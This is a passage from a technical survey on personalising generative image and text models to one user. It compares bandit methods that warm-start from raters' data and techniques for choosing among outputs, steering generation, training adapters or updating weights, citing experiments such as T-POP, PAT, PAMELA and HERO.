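Adding raters makes the problem worse because it shrinks the allowance for uncertainty but not the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues prove that the wait is at least exp(Δ²n/16) − 1 rounds, where n is the number of raters and Δ is the disagreement about the watercolour, here 0.2. With 8,000 raters, that is about 485 million rounds. Yet the same system has no regret with a user who shares the raters' taste, while a system that learned from scratch would have the regret in the last column with either user. A builder therefore can't judge a warm start by its results with typical users.

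### Learning how much weight the raters deserve

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, ARRoW-CB, trains several versions of the system side by side. Each version minimises

w × (loss on the user's feedback) + (1 − w) × (loss on the raters' data)

with a different weight w between 0 and 1. In each round, the system uses the weight that would have done best on the user's feedback so far. It also shows a random output in a small share of rounds, 1.25% in most of the experiments, so that it keeps learning about outputs it would otherwise avoid. One of the candidate weights is w = 1, which ignores the raters. The system's guarantee is therefore never worse than that of the same learner without the raters' data, apart from a small cost of searching among the weights.

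Zhang and colleagues tested ARRoW-CB on 524 classification datasets, where the system chose a label and found out only whether that choice was correct. They corrupted the warm-start labels to different degrees. When a quarter of these labels were systematically wrong, ARRoW-CB with eight candidate weights beat every alternative, including learning from scratch. When all of them were wrong, learning from scratch did best and ARRoW-CB was slightly behind. When all of them were right, following the warm-start data without experimenting worked best.

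More random choices helped ARRoW-CB detect bad data sooner but made it perform worse when the data were good. Every test had at least 100 warm-start examples and nearly three times as many online rounds, so even the shortest lasted almost 300 rounds. A user who gives 20 scores may leave before the system finds a good weight.

### What a bound on the disagreement buys

Ideally, a system would benefit from the raters' data when they fit the user and do no worse than learning from scratch when they don't. Cheung and Lyu (2024) prove in *Leveraging (Biased) Information* that, even with unlimited scores from the raters, no algorithm can guarantee both without some limit on how far the raters and the user may differ.

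To see why, suppose the user's scores in the photograph and watercolour example now have a standard deviation of 0.5. A typical user's scores for the watercolour average 0.4 and an unusual user's average 0.6. Each score moves the log-odds between these two possibilities by 0.08 on average, so moving from even odds to 20 to 1 takes about 37 watercolours. Showing that many to a typical user adds 3.7 to the regret. A system that avoids this loss by showing only five will often fail to recognise the unusual user, because the average of five scores has a standard deviation of 0.22.

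Cheung and Lyu's algorithm, MIN-UCB, therefore needs an upper bound V, for each output, on the difference between the raters' average score and the user's. Suppose 396 raters gave the tinted photograph an average score of 1.3, and the user has scored it four times, with an average of 1.4. For simplicity, let the allowance for uncertainty be 4/√(number of scores), and let V = 0.3.

1. The system calculates an upper bound from the user's scores alone, which is 1.4 + 4/√4 = 3.4.
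2. It calculates a second upper bound from all 400 scores. Their average is 1.30 and the allowance for uncertainty is 0.20. The system adds V times the raters' share of the scores, which is 0.30, so the bound is 1.80.
3. It keeps the smaller bound, 1.80. Both bounds are probably above the user's true average, so the smaller one probably is too.
4. It does the same for the other pictures, shows the one whose remaining bound is highest, and updates the bounds with the user's score.

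With V = 3, the second bound would be about 4.5, so the system would use the first and ignore the raters. With V = 0.3, the system switches to the first bound later, after it has collected more of the user's own scores. If the user's scores still average 1.4 after 400 of them, the first bound is 1.60 and the second is 1.64.

The raters' data help to rule out an inferior output when V is small compared with g, the amount by which the user prefers their best output to it. Learning from scratch adds regret of the order of (log T)/g for each inferior output. With M raters' scores for that output, MIN-UCB reduces this by

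M × g × max(1 − ω/g, 0)², where ω = V + (raters' average − user's average)

Suppose g = 0.5, M = 100 and the raters agree with the user. Ignoring constants, the reduction is 32 when V = 0.1, 2 when V = 0.4, and zero once V reaches 0.5. The direction of any disagreement also matters. When V = 0.1, raters who underrate the inferior output by 0.1 raise the reduction to 50, because they steer the system away from something the user dislikes. Raters who overrate it by 0.1 lower the reduction to 18. Cheung and Lyu also prove that no algorithm can do much better with the same information.

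In simulated problems with four options, MIN-UCB performed like a learner without the raters' data when V was loose, while a version that always used the pooled bound did worse.

V is hard to choose in practice. A builder can measure how far set-aside raters are from the average, but a V that covers 95% of them gives no guarantee to the other 5%, who need it most. A V that covers everyone will often exceed g, and then the raters' data don't help. *Hybrid Combinatorial Multi-armed Bandits with Probabilistically Triggered Arms* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the rule to systems that choose several items at once and discusses learning V from the user. However, confirming that V is small may take more feedback than the raters' data save, and the data are of little use anyway if V is large.

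Weaker guarantees are possible without V. The robust method in *Contextual Online Pricing with (Biased) Offline Data* (2025) always has sublinear regret, so its average regret per round approaches zero, and it beats learning from scratch when the disagreement is small. This is compatible with the impossibility result because sublinear regret can still exceed the regret of learning from scratch. ARRoW-CB doesn't need V either, but Cheung and Lyu note that its regret bound grows at least as fast as T^(2/3), compared with about √T for standard methods. *Best Arm Identification with Possibly Biased Offline Data* (Yang, Tan and Cheung, 2025) proves a similar limit for systems that only need to find the best output.

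### When the raters mislead about one trait only

A user may share the raters' taste for realism but not their taste in colour. A single limit on the distance between the vectors θ and ϑ can't express this. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, prove that, given only such a limit ρ, even a system that knows ϑ exactly has worst-case regret of the order of min(ρT, √(dT)), because the disagreement could lie in a direction that affects which output is best.

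They instead give each direction its own limit. In the simplest case, where each direction is one feature, the system assumes

Σ m_j (θ_j − ϑ_j)² ≤ ρ²

so the weights on feature j can differ by at most ρ/√m_j. With ρ = 1, m = 100 for realism and m = 1 for colour, the user's weight on realism lies within 0.1 of the raters' and the weight on colour within 1. Consider two pictures that differ by 0.7 in realism and not at all in colour. The raters' vector predicts the difference in the user's scores to within 0.07, so the system probably doesn't need to test it. If the pictures differ by 0.7 in colour instead, the prediction could be wrong by 0.7, and the system has to ask the user.

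Han and colleagues' algorithm, Ellipsoidal-MINUCB, calculates two intervals for each output's score, one from the user's feedback alone and one that also uses the raters' data and widens according to these limits. It keeps the smaller upper end and the larger lower end. If any outputs still have wide intervals, the algorithm shows the user one of them to learn more about it. Otherwise, it drops every output whose upper end is below another's lower end and repeats with a stricter standard for width. In the worst case, its regret is of the same order as that of a standard learner without offline data. If the raters and the user agree and the raters' data leave only r of the d directions uncertain, regret grows roughly with √(rT) instead of √(dT). For d = 100 and r = 4, √(rT) is one-fifth of √(dT).

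A second version of the algorithm estimates the limits from the gap between the user's apparent vector and the raters', and revises them as feedback arrives. Before the user has scored anything, the estimated limits are so wide that the interval from the pooled data is no more useful than the user's own. This version is safer than guessing the limits, but it loses most of the benefit in the first few rounds, when a warm start should help most.

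The main experiment was a simulation with five outputs and five features. The user's vector was (s, 1, 1, 1, 1) and the raters' was (1, s, 1, 1, 1), with s set to 1.1, 2 or 10. The results followed the pattern the theory predicts, and the version that estimated its limits was more conservative. These experiments do not show that real people's tastes allow a builder to set useful limits in advance. Higashi found that disagreement about art lay mostly along the direction from abstract to figurative, which suggests that some datasets would allow it.

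### Relying on the raters first and exploring later

In a short session, experimenting may lose more reward than it gains. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) presents LinOtO, an algorithm that allows more experimentation as the number of rounds grows. LinOtO first sets a baseline score slightly below what the offline data almost guarantee. In each round, it chooses between a cautious output, which has the highest lower confidence bound, and an optimistic output, which has the highest upper bound. It shows the optimistic output only if that output's lower bound, added to the lower bounds of all outputs already shown, exceeds the baseline's total over the same rounds.

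Suppose the baseline is 1.2 and the lower bounds are 1.3 for the cautious picture and 0.85 for the optimistic one. Each cautious choice adds 0.1 to the budget and trying the optimistic picture uses 0.35, so the system can try it after four cautious rounds. Chandak and colleagues prove that, with high probability, LinOtO stays close to both a purely online method and a cautious offline one.

However, LinOtO assumes that the offline data and the online rewards come from the same preference vector. According to Han and colleagues, the method in *Online Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits with Offline data*, by Vijayan, Shanmugam and colleagues, makes the same assumption. If the user differs from the raters, the photograph's lower bound may be 1.9 when the user would score it 1.3. LinOtO would then treat the photograph as the safe choice and add to the budget each time the photograph disappointed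 the user. A natural fix is to widen the intervals based on a limit on the disagreement, but Chandak and colleagues' guarantees don't cover this change.

### Paying for an informative test

After a good warm start, the remaining uncertainty is often about an unlikely possibility with large consequences. In the example below, the raters' data suggest a 95% chance that the user has the usual taste and a 5% chance of a rare one. The example assumes that a single reaction to the bold picture or the test picture reveals which taste the user has.

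| Picture | Score for the usual taste | Score for the rare taste | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' favourite | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Bold picture | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 |
| Test picture | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.17 |

Posterior sampling never shows the test picture, because that picture isn't the best for either taste. Each round, it has a 5% chance of showing the bold picture. Over 20 rounds, a typical user has a 64% chance of seeing the bold picture and losing 1.0, while a user with the rare taste loses about 12 on average before the bold picture appears.

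Information-directed sampling chooses the output with the lowest value of

(expected regret)² / (information gain + η)

where the information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the user and η is a setting that is zero in the basic version. The favourite provides no information here, so its value is infinite, and the test picture has the lowest value of the three. It costs a typical user 0.1 and a user with the rare taste 1.5, after which the system shows the right picture every time. Chen (2026), in *Information-Directed Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, proves that in cases of this kind the rule's regret can be lower than that of posterior sampling by a constant factor. Chen also tested it on simulated bandits and control tasks, and found it most beneficial when the offline data were informative but left a bias or an unlikely possibility that a well-chosen action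 could resolve.

The rule can perform badly in the same example. Always showing the favourite has an expected regret of 0.05 per round, so the test is worthwhile only in a session of at least four rounds, but the basic rule runs it even in a session of one. Setting η to 0.1 discourages wasteful tests, but here it makes the rule show the favourite every time and never discover the rare taste. And if the raters' data have reduced the probability of the rare taste to zero, the rule assigns no value to testing for it. Chen's regret bound averages over users drawn from the belief that the offline data produced, so it gives no guarantee when that belief is wrong, and only the experiments covered a biased starting belief.

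### When the raters gave comparisons

Most of these guarantees assume numerical feedback both offline and online. ARRoW-CB needs the raters to give a cost for every option and the user to give a cost for the chosen option. MIN-UCB, Ellipsoidal-MINUCB and LinOtO average or fit scores from both sources, and Chen's regret bound assumes numerical observations with Gaussian noise.

These methods can't use comparisons directly, because comparisons don't give any picture's average score, and the estimated gaps between scores depend on β. A builder therefore can't calculate MIN-UCB's pooled average, and a limit V on the difference between raters' and users' scores has no clear meaning until the builder fixes the scale.

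For comparisons, *Learning Across the Gap*, by He, Wang and colleagues (2025), gives regret bounds for using offline preferences to improve a standard online bandit algorithm. It criticises earlier methods for assuming that feedback has the same type and distribution in both phases. There is also a regret analysis for warmPref-PS, with its closeness parameter λ. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* stresses that this analysis differs entirely from the one for offline rewards. But the warmPref-PS analysis concerns Bayesian regret, an average that can be low even if the algorithm serves a few unusual users very badly.

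A system could represent preferences as a vector and learn from both raters' comparisons and the user's scores. None of these works proves that such a system would match learning from scratch for every user while also benefiting from direction-by-direction limits. One could fit ϑ to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model and use the result as the offline estimate in Ellipsoidal-MINUCB. A proof would have to account for the unknown β and for the error from fitting choices instead of scores.

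### Protecting one user in practice

In Zhang and colleagues' example, the raters and the user agree exactly about the photograph, so the user's reaction to a photograph can't reveal that the warm start is misleading. The system has to test something else early, preferably an output that the average rater disliked but some raters loved. In the original cat example, showing one watercolour makes a typical user 0.7 worse off.

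A single low score isn't a good warning sign, because the user may simply score harshly. Repeated errors in the same direction, or a clear reversal of the raters' order, are more informative. CODuel's gate compares two learners' predictions across all users, and a builder can make a similar comparison for each user. Before every response, the system records how probable that response is under the warm start and under a learner that uses only this user's feedback. It then multiplies the ratios:

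R = product of (probability under the user-only learner / probability under the warm start)

If the warm start's predictions are correct, the chance that R ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the system checks. If each response is 1.5 times as probable under the user-only learner as under the warm start, R passes 20 after eight responses. R will usually take longer, because a learner trained only on this user's feedback predicts poorly at first.

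The system can also discount the raters' data from the beginning. In the earlier example of the independent-error model, the user needed 1,000 scores to move the estimate halfway. Multiplying the precision of the raters' average by 0.001 reduces this to one score. However, noise then affects typical users more. If a typical user's true weight on realism is 2 and one noisy score suggests 1.5, the estimate falls to 1.75, whereas without the discount it would hardly move.

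Keeping some prior probability for unusual users does less harm to typical ones. Suppose the prior gives 95% to the raters' population and 5% to a broad distribution like CODuel's. If each of an unusual user's responses is 1.5 times as probable under the broad distribution, that distribution becomes the more probable one after eight responses, or after four if it starts at 20%. With posterior sampling, a typical user sees an output chosen from the broad distribution in about 5% of the first rounds, or 20% with the larger starting probability. If each such output adds 0.7 to the regret, the average increase per round is 0.035 or 0.14 respectively, and it falls as the user's responses make the broad distribution less probable.

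Falling back to learning from the user's feedback alone is the strongest protection. If the system does this when R reaches 20, it wrongly abandons the warm start for at most 5% of typical users. In the example with 100 raters, such a user loses about 3 over 74 rounds because the system learns from scratch, but the average loss across all typical users is no more than about 0.16. The fallback comes too late for an unusual user who leaves after six responses, so it can't replace a cautious prior.

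The system can discard what it learned from the raters in stages. It can first drop their average weights but keep the learned features and directions, since an unusual user may still differ from the average in the same ways that raters differ from one another. PReF starts every user this way and needed about five answers to overtake a pooled model, which gives a rough idea of how many extra answers a typical user would have to give if the system mistook them for an unusual one. If predictions are still poor after this first step, the user's taste probably lies outside the learned directions, and the system should start learning in all directions.

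## Changing what the generative model produces for the user

A system can use its estimate of the user's taste to change what the user sees at four levels, ordered here from lightest to heaviest. The first is choosing among outputs, where the generator produces several candidates as usual and the system shows the one with the highest predicted score. The second is steering, where the system intervenes during generation without changing the model's weights. It might favour certain words, rewrite the prompt or adjust the random noise from which an image starts. The third is training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen model. The fourth is updating the model's own weights for this user.

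All four usually start from a model that its developers have already tuned on many raters' comparisons, so the user gets a warm start even if the system has no other data about people's tastes.

### The reference model as a warm start

Let π(x) be the probability that the reference model produces output x, r(x) the user's reward for it, and p(x) its probability after adaptation. With a penalty of strength τ for leaving the reference model, the system looks for the p that maximises

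Σ p(x) r(x) − τ Σ p(x) log[p(x)/π(x)]

The first sum is the average reward. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far p has moved from π. At the best p, moving a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total, so r(x) − τ log[p(x)/π(x)] must have the same value for every output. Solving for p(x) gives

p(x) = π(x) exp(r(x)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, prove a version of this result for diffusion models, which generate an image by gradually removing noise.

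The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the likelihood. A user might like woodcuts even though the reference model rarely makes them.

| Style | Reference probability | User's reward | After adaptation, τ = 1 | After adaptation, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 0.90 | 0 | 67% | 16% |
| Drawing | 0.09 | 1 | 18% | 12% |
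| Woodcut | 0.01 | 3 | 15% | 72% |

With τ = 1, the user still gets a photograph two times in three, even though the system knows their rewards exactly. Woodcuts become more common than photographs only when 3/τ exceeds log 90, so τ must be below about 0.67.

Woodcuts may be rare because of the raters' preferences. General alignment often follows the same formula, with the raters' reward in place of the user's. Suppose woodcuts made up 20% of outputs before general alignment, and the raters scored every other style 3 points higher. With τ = 1, general alignment cuts the share of woodcuts to 1.2%. If a new user scores woodcuts 3 points higher than everything else, adaptation with the same τ only brings the share back to 20%, because the user's preference cancels the raters'. The raters' taste stays in the reference model no matter how well the system learns the user's.

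Rarity also slows down learning, because the user can't react to an output until it appears. An output with probability 0.01 takes 100 samples on average to appear and has only an 18% chance of appearing in the first 20. In the example, general alignment raised the average wait for a woodcut from 5 samples to about 81.

One remedy is to generate from an optimistic reward, which Uehara and colleagues form by adding a bonus to outputs whose reward is still uncertain. Suppose the system predicts the same reward for all three styles but adds 3 to woodcuts because it has no information about their reward. With τ = 1, woodcuts' share of the outputs rises from 1% to 17%, so one appears after about six samples on average. If the raters' data show strong disagreement about woodcuts, the system can also put the word "woodcut" in an early prompt instead of waiting for the model to generate one by chance.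 Neither remedy works for an output that the reference model can't produce, because reweighting by reward leaves a probability of zero at zero.

### Choosing among candidates

Choosing among candidates works well only if the user likes at least one of them. If 1% of the model's outputs are woodcuts, a batch of four contains at least one about 4% of the time. UserAlign chooses from larger pools, but it requires the user to make new comparisons for every request.

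In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*, Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) avoid this repetition by learning the user's taste once, during onboarding, and using it for later requests. The outputs are app screens that a language model writes as code. To build the starting data, GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro produced four versions of each of 100 screens, and 20 participants judged the same 600 pairs. On average, two participants agreed on 62% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 72% for forms but only 54% to 57% for login, camera, media-player and terms pages.

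To understand the disagreement, the researchers asked the participants to explain their choices on the 106 most evenly divided pairs, and 13 did so. Each person's reasons were fairly consistent across screens. Scores for how much someone emphasised readability over visual polish correlated at 0.92 between halves of the data, and scores for simplicity over completeness correlated at 0.84. These scores are based on people's explanations, which may be more consistent than their choices.

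A new user makes eight choices between pairs of screens, which takes two or three minutes. The system selects each pair based on earlier answers and uses the answers to give each of the 20 original participants a weight. To predict the new user's choice between two unseen screens, it finds similar earlier pairs and combines the participants' choices on them according to these weights. Suppose three participants have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and on similar pairs the first two chose the light screen and the third chose the dark one. The system gives the light screen a 90% chance. It ranks the candidate screens and shows the best.

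In a test with 12 new people, participants preferred the screens this system chose over those from every baseline. One baseline generated screens from general design guidelines, and another from the participant's written preferences. A system can apparently learn more about a person's visual taste from eight choices than from their own description, although 12 participants are too few to measure the advantage precisely. As with LoRe, the weights can't represent a taste that none of the original participants had.

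### Steering a frozen language model

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, use this to change an answer while the model is writing it. A small neural network learns a reward r from the user's choices, and the system adds that reward to the model's probability for each possible next token v:

score(v) = π(v | text so far) + ω r(text so far, followed by v)

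The setting ω controls the strength of personalisation, so raising it has a similar effect to lowering τ. Suppose the model gives one opening word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.1, while the reward network scores them 0.2 and 0.9. With ω = 1, the combined scores are 0.8 and 1.0, and the system picks the second word.

Each round of T-POP has four steps.

1. The system writes a first answer by always taking the token with the highest score.
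2. Alongside it, the system writes a second answer with an extra bonus for tokens that would make the comparison more informative about the reward network's weights. The bonus comes from a matrix of past comparisons, much like the one PReF uses to select questions.
3. The user picks one of the two answers.
4. The system retrains the reward network on all the user's choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry model. This can happen in the background while the user reads or asks the next question.

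T-POP's scoring rule adds a token's probability to the reward term, whereas the penalised optimum uses the logarithm of that probability. Under the penalised optimum, a token with probability 0.01 needs a reward advantage of 4.5τ to become as likely as one with probability 0.90. Under T-POP's rule with ω = 1, an advantage of 0.89 is enough. To limit the risk of nonsense, T-POP considers only the 40 most probable tokens for each of the two answers.

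Qu and colleagues tested T-POP only with simulated users. GPT-4o made each user's choices, following an instruction to prefer creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. The table gives the results for the concise user with Llama-3.1-8B on one set of questions. The scores come from ArmoRM, an existing reward model that was not used to make the choices.

| Method | Choices from the simulated user | Score |
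|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | None | 0.39 |
| Preference stated in the prompt | None | 0.44 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP after its score levelled off | About 40 to 60 | 0.66 |
| AMULET, an earlier steering method | None | 0.67 |

T-POP learned quickly, but with Llama it had almost no advantage over AMULET, which collects no feedback. Averaged over all four preferences, T-POP scored 0.535 and AMULET scored 0.533. T-POP beat AMULET by 20% with Mistral-7B and by 28% with Qwen2-7B.

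A test with deliberately reversed choices suggests that part of the improvement in these scores comes from something other than learning the user's preference. When 30% of the choices were wrong, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. With half wrong, it was still 0.610, although such choices contain no information about the user. With 90% wrong, a system that learned from them should have moved towards long answers, yet it scored 0.493, higher than the 0.451 for an untrained reward network.

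The simulated preferences are also easy to put into words. A real user who wants concise answers can ask for them. T-POP would be more useful for tastes that people can't describe, but those are hard to simulate with a one-line instruction.

T-POP took about 23 seconds to answer a query, with answers limited to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words), while AMULET took 11 seconds. T-POP starts each user with an untrained reward network, so its only warm start is the frozen language model. Training the reward network on other people's comparisons first could probably shorten the learning phase.

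### Steering images towards one person's taste

*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does use other people's choices. Its system, PAT, learns from Pick-a-Pic, a public collection of people's choices between generated images. A vision-language model labelled 50,000 of the images with about 512 attributes, such as art style, palette and mood. An autoencoder, a network that compresses data and then reconstructs them, reduced these attributes to 50 dimensions, and an evaluator learned to score any image on each dimension. Each user has a vector of 50 weights, which is the population's vector plus a personal deviation, as in the hierarchical prior.

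The data came from 631 real users. For each user, Bai and colleagues held out 50 choices and fitted the weights to the rest. 390 of the users had more than 60 choices left for fitting. PAT predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices correctly, compared with 69.5% when all users had the same weights. Personal weights improved accuracy by 5.5 to 7.9 percentage points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20 training choices.

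That is a much larger benefit than the studies of chatbot answers found. Visual taste may be more personal, or it may depend less on the request. But some of the benefit could come from comparisons for the same prompt being in both the training and test data, which holding out whole prompts would prevent.

PAT personalises a new image by searching for better starting noise, leaving the generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, unchanged. It generates an image, calculates how small changes to the noise would affect the user's predicted reward, adjusts the noise to increase that reward, and repeats this 30 times. This can find images that would rarely come up by chance, but each request needs at least 30 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

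The evaluation of the new images used real users' past choices but no new judgments from them. GPT-5.5 read 10 of a user's recorded choices, wrote a profile and judged which of two images suited that profile better. It preferred PAT's images to the ordinary generator's 63.0% of the time, compared with 58.5% for a method that fine-tunes the generator to follow a user profile and 55.7% for adding a written profile to the prompt. PAT's images did not score consistently higher on four general measures of image quality and fit to the prompt, so the judge was probably not just rewarding better-looking pictures. It is unknown whether the 631 users would have made the same choices as GPT-5.5, and an earlier model, GPT-4o, was a poor stand-in for the participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial.

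### Two tests with the people themselves

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, collected about 70,000 ratings from about 200 people on 5,077 images from recent generators, with 15 ratings per image. Their predictor, PAMELA, uses the image, its prompt, a learned vector for each rater, and demographic details such as age. For a new user who has rated 15 images, PAMELA finds the five raters with the most similar taste and blends their vectors.

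For 27 new people, PAMELA put 66.3% of image pairs in the right order, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, a strong reward model of general taste. The harder test used pairs on which people disagreed, where a model that gives everyone the same prediction is right half the time. PAMELA was right on 61.4% of these pairs for people in its training data and 55.2% for new people. Fifteen ratings from a new person therefore gave only a little information about how that person's taste differed from other people's.

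Maerten and colleagues had a language model write 20 variations of the user's prompt, generated an image from each, and kept the prompt whose image PAMELA scored highest for that user. They repeated this up to five times, so one request could require 100 images.

Six raters from the training data then made 7,650 comparisons between images for 18 prompts, without knowing how each image was made. The researchers converted the results to Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. The last column below shows these ratings as the chance of beating the unoptimised image.

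| Images | Elo rating | Chance of beating the unoptimised image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for this person's taste | 1065 | 57% |
| Optimised for another participant's taste | 1038 | 53% |
| Unoptimised | 1016 | 50% |
| Optimised for Q-Align, a general quality model | 922 | 37% |
| Optimised for HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |

Most studies of personalisation omit the comparison in the second row. It shows that 22 of the 49 points gained over the unoptimised image came from changes that also suited other participants' tastes. The remaining 27 points correspond to a 54% chance that a person prefers their own version to somebody else's. These six people were also experienced raters (people in the dataset had judged 365 images on average), so the effect would probably be smaller for someone who has rated 15.

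An older study found a far larger effect by asking people to explain their taste. Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024), in *ViPer*, invited 20 people to write comments on 8 to 20 images. A model turned the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes, such as "gloomy" or "vibrant colours". The system added the liked attributes to the numerical representation of every later prompt and subtracted the disliked ones:

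adapted prompt = original prompt + s × (liked attributes − disliked attributes)

It adjusted the generator's denoising steps in the same direction. The user controls s with a slider, and s = 0 gives the ordinary image.

Participants then ranked eight images for each prompt, one of which was personalised for them. They ranked that image first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were ordinary images, and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were personalised for other people, compared with 12.5% by chance. If the seven images personalised for others were equally attractive, 65.4% corresponds under the Bradley-Terry model to about a 93% chance that a participant would prefer their own image to any one of them.

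The gap between 54% and 93% is too large to attribute to the feedback alone. ViPer changed images from one art style to another, whereas PAMELA's optimisation mostly altered features such as lighting and viewpoint. Participants who had written that they liked gloomy pictures may also have recognised the gloomy image as the one made for them. Still, a system could use such comments to set the user's initial weights and then correct them using the user's choices.

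### How strongly to follow the learned reward

In Maerten and colleagues' study, optimising images for HPSv3 or Q-Align made them worse. Both reward models predict people's judgments reasonably well on ordinary images, but the optimisation found images that the models scored too highly. The researchers describe these images as oversaturated and generic.

In the woodcut example, suppose one output in 10,000 is a garish picture that the user would hate, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a 5. With τ = 1, adaptation raises its share of the outputs to about 1%. With τ = 0.5, which gave the user many more woodcuts, its share is 28%. Lowering τ favours the outputs with the highest predicted rewards, whether or not the predictions are correct.

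T-POP showed the same pattern, with scores that were best at ω = 1 and fell at 2 and 5. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to text that had a high reward at the expense of coherence. A reward learned from a few choices contains more errors than one learned from thousands, so the system should stay close to the reference model at first and move further from it as its predictions improve. Choosing among a few candidates is safer in this respect, because a batch of four would contain the garish picture only once in 2,500 requests.

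The best value of τ depends on the user's taste, and the system can test it, for example by occasionally showing the user two versions that differ only in the strength of personalisation. In ViPer, the decision is entirely the user's, who sets the strength with a slider.

### Training on one person's labels

*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024), developed for Stable Diffusion 1.5, takes the opposite approach. It changes the generator through an adapter and learns what the person wants without a large pretrained reward model or other people's preferences.

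In each round, the person sees 64 images for one prompt, labels each as good or bad and picks the best. A small network learns a representation in which the good images lie closer to the best one than the bad images do. Each image's similarity to the best becomes its reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the adapter to make high-reward images more probable. This similarity is more informative than the labels. In one task, it led to a success rate of 91%, compared with 78% when every good image earned the same reward.

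HERO also helps when the model rarely produces what the person wants. It starts the next round from noise close to the noise that produced the good images, with about half the new images starting near the noise that produced the best one. After one success, the system no longer relies on chance alone to produce another. The method still needs that first success, and if the model produces what the person wants 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that the first 64 images contain no example.

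Three real evaluators each gave 512 labels per task and then judged the results.

| Prompt | Ordinary model | Prompt rewritten by GPT-4 | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 35% | 48% | 81% |
| Black cat inside a cardboard box | 42% | 37% | 75% |
| Narcissus reflected in a spring | 41% | 28% | 91% |
| Mountains from a train window | 41% | 94% | 99.5% |

HERO reached a 34% success rate at correcting malformed hands with 1,152 labels, about the same as an earlier method reached with 5,000. But labeling 512 images for a single prompt still takes 26 minutes at three seconds per image. For the mountains, rewriting the prompt worked nearly as well without any labels.

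Most of these tasks had correct answers, so they were a weak test of personal taste. The clearest sign of personalisation came from the mountain prompt, for which one evaluator preferred green scenery and another preferred snow. When Hiranaka and colleagues gave the two adapted models a new prompt about a hiker on a hilltop, the images still reflected each evaluator's preference. This example involves only two people, so it doesn't measure how often tastes carry over to new prompts.

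Updating a generator with a general learning algorithm can take much more feedback. Uehara and colleagues used 15,360 scores from an automatic predictor, rather than a person, to raise the aesthetic quality of Stable Diffusion's images. Their method collects scores in four rounds and updates the generator after each. It uses an uncertainty bonus to encourage exploration, and penalties for moving away from both the original model and the previous version. It reached 8.2 on the predictor's scale, compared with 7.2 when the system collected all the scores before training. Learning in rounds without the bonus and the penalty for leaving the previous version reached only 6.2, so collecting feedback online helped only when the system explored deliberately and changed the generator gradually.

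### Feedback, delay, storage and reversal

| Level | Example | Feedback in the experiments | Extra work per request | Stored for each user | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing | Peng and colleagues | 8 comparisons | Generate and rank several candidates | 20 weights | Stop ranking |
| Steering, prompt | PAMELA | 15 ratings for newcomers' predictions, many more in the image test | Up to 100 images | One vector | Use the original prompt |
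| Steering, noise | PAT | At least 11 past choices, usually over 60 | 30 rounds of noise adjustment | 50 weights | Start from ordinary noise |
| Steering, decoding | T-POP | 5 to 60 simulated choices | About 23 seconds per answer in total | A small network | Set ω to zero |
| Adapter | HERO | 512 labels per prompt | Little once training ends | Adapter weights and saved noise | Remove the adapter |
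| Model weights | Uehara and colleagues | 15,360 simulated scores | Little once training ends | Changed weights, up to a full copy of the model | Restore the earlier weights |

The amounts in the feedback column depend mainly on how each system learns the user's reward, so heavier levels don't always need more feedback. HERO needs hundreds of labels because it learns a reward from scratch for each prompt, whereas PAT estimates only 50 weights because other people's data supplied the dimensions. Once a system has learned a reward, it can use it at any level. For example, a builder could train an adapter on PAT's predicted scores without asking the user for more feedback, though the adapter would also learn the errors in those scores.

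The main trade-off is that an adapter is trained once, while steering adds computation to every request. Steering suits someone who generates a few images a week, but an adapter may take less computation overall for someone who generates hundreds a day. Training takes time, however, so an adapter can't easily be updated after each choice the user makes.

Storage matters most for services with many users. Fifty weights per user take about 200 bytes, or 200 megabytes for a million users. An adapter with 10 million weights takes about 20 megabytes per user, or 20 terabytes for a million users. Storing a separate copy of an 8-billion-parameter model for each of a million users would take 16 petabytes.

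A short vector is also easier to correct than an adapter. If a user gets tired of woodcuts, the system can change the entries in the vector that favour them and keep everything else. An adapter may have learned woodcuts along with muted colours and a certain way of drawing faces, so removing it loses all three. Updating the model's weights also makes unwanted side effects harder to detect, including the loss of safety properties that general alignment had added.

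For most new users, it is sensible to start by having the system choose among generated candidates. If a user rejects whole batches, the system should first generate more varied candidates, because its predictions of their taste may be accurate even when none of the candidates suit them. Steering becomes worthwhile when the predicted favourites consistently match the user's choices but the model rarely generates such candidates without steering. Training an adapter makes sense later, for a frequent user whose taste has been stable long enough to justify it.

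## Deciding what one user's feedback may not change

A learning algorithm adapts to the user wherever their feedback disagrees with the raters' preferences. This is right for matters of taste, such as watercolours, but general preference data also contain judgments about whether an answer is accurate, safe, or likely to hurt someone other than the user.

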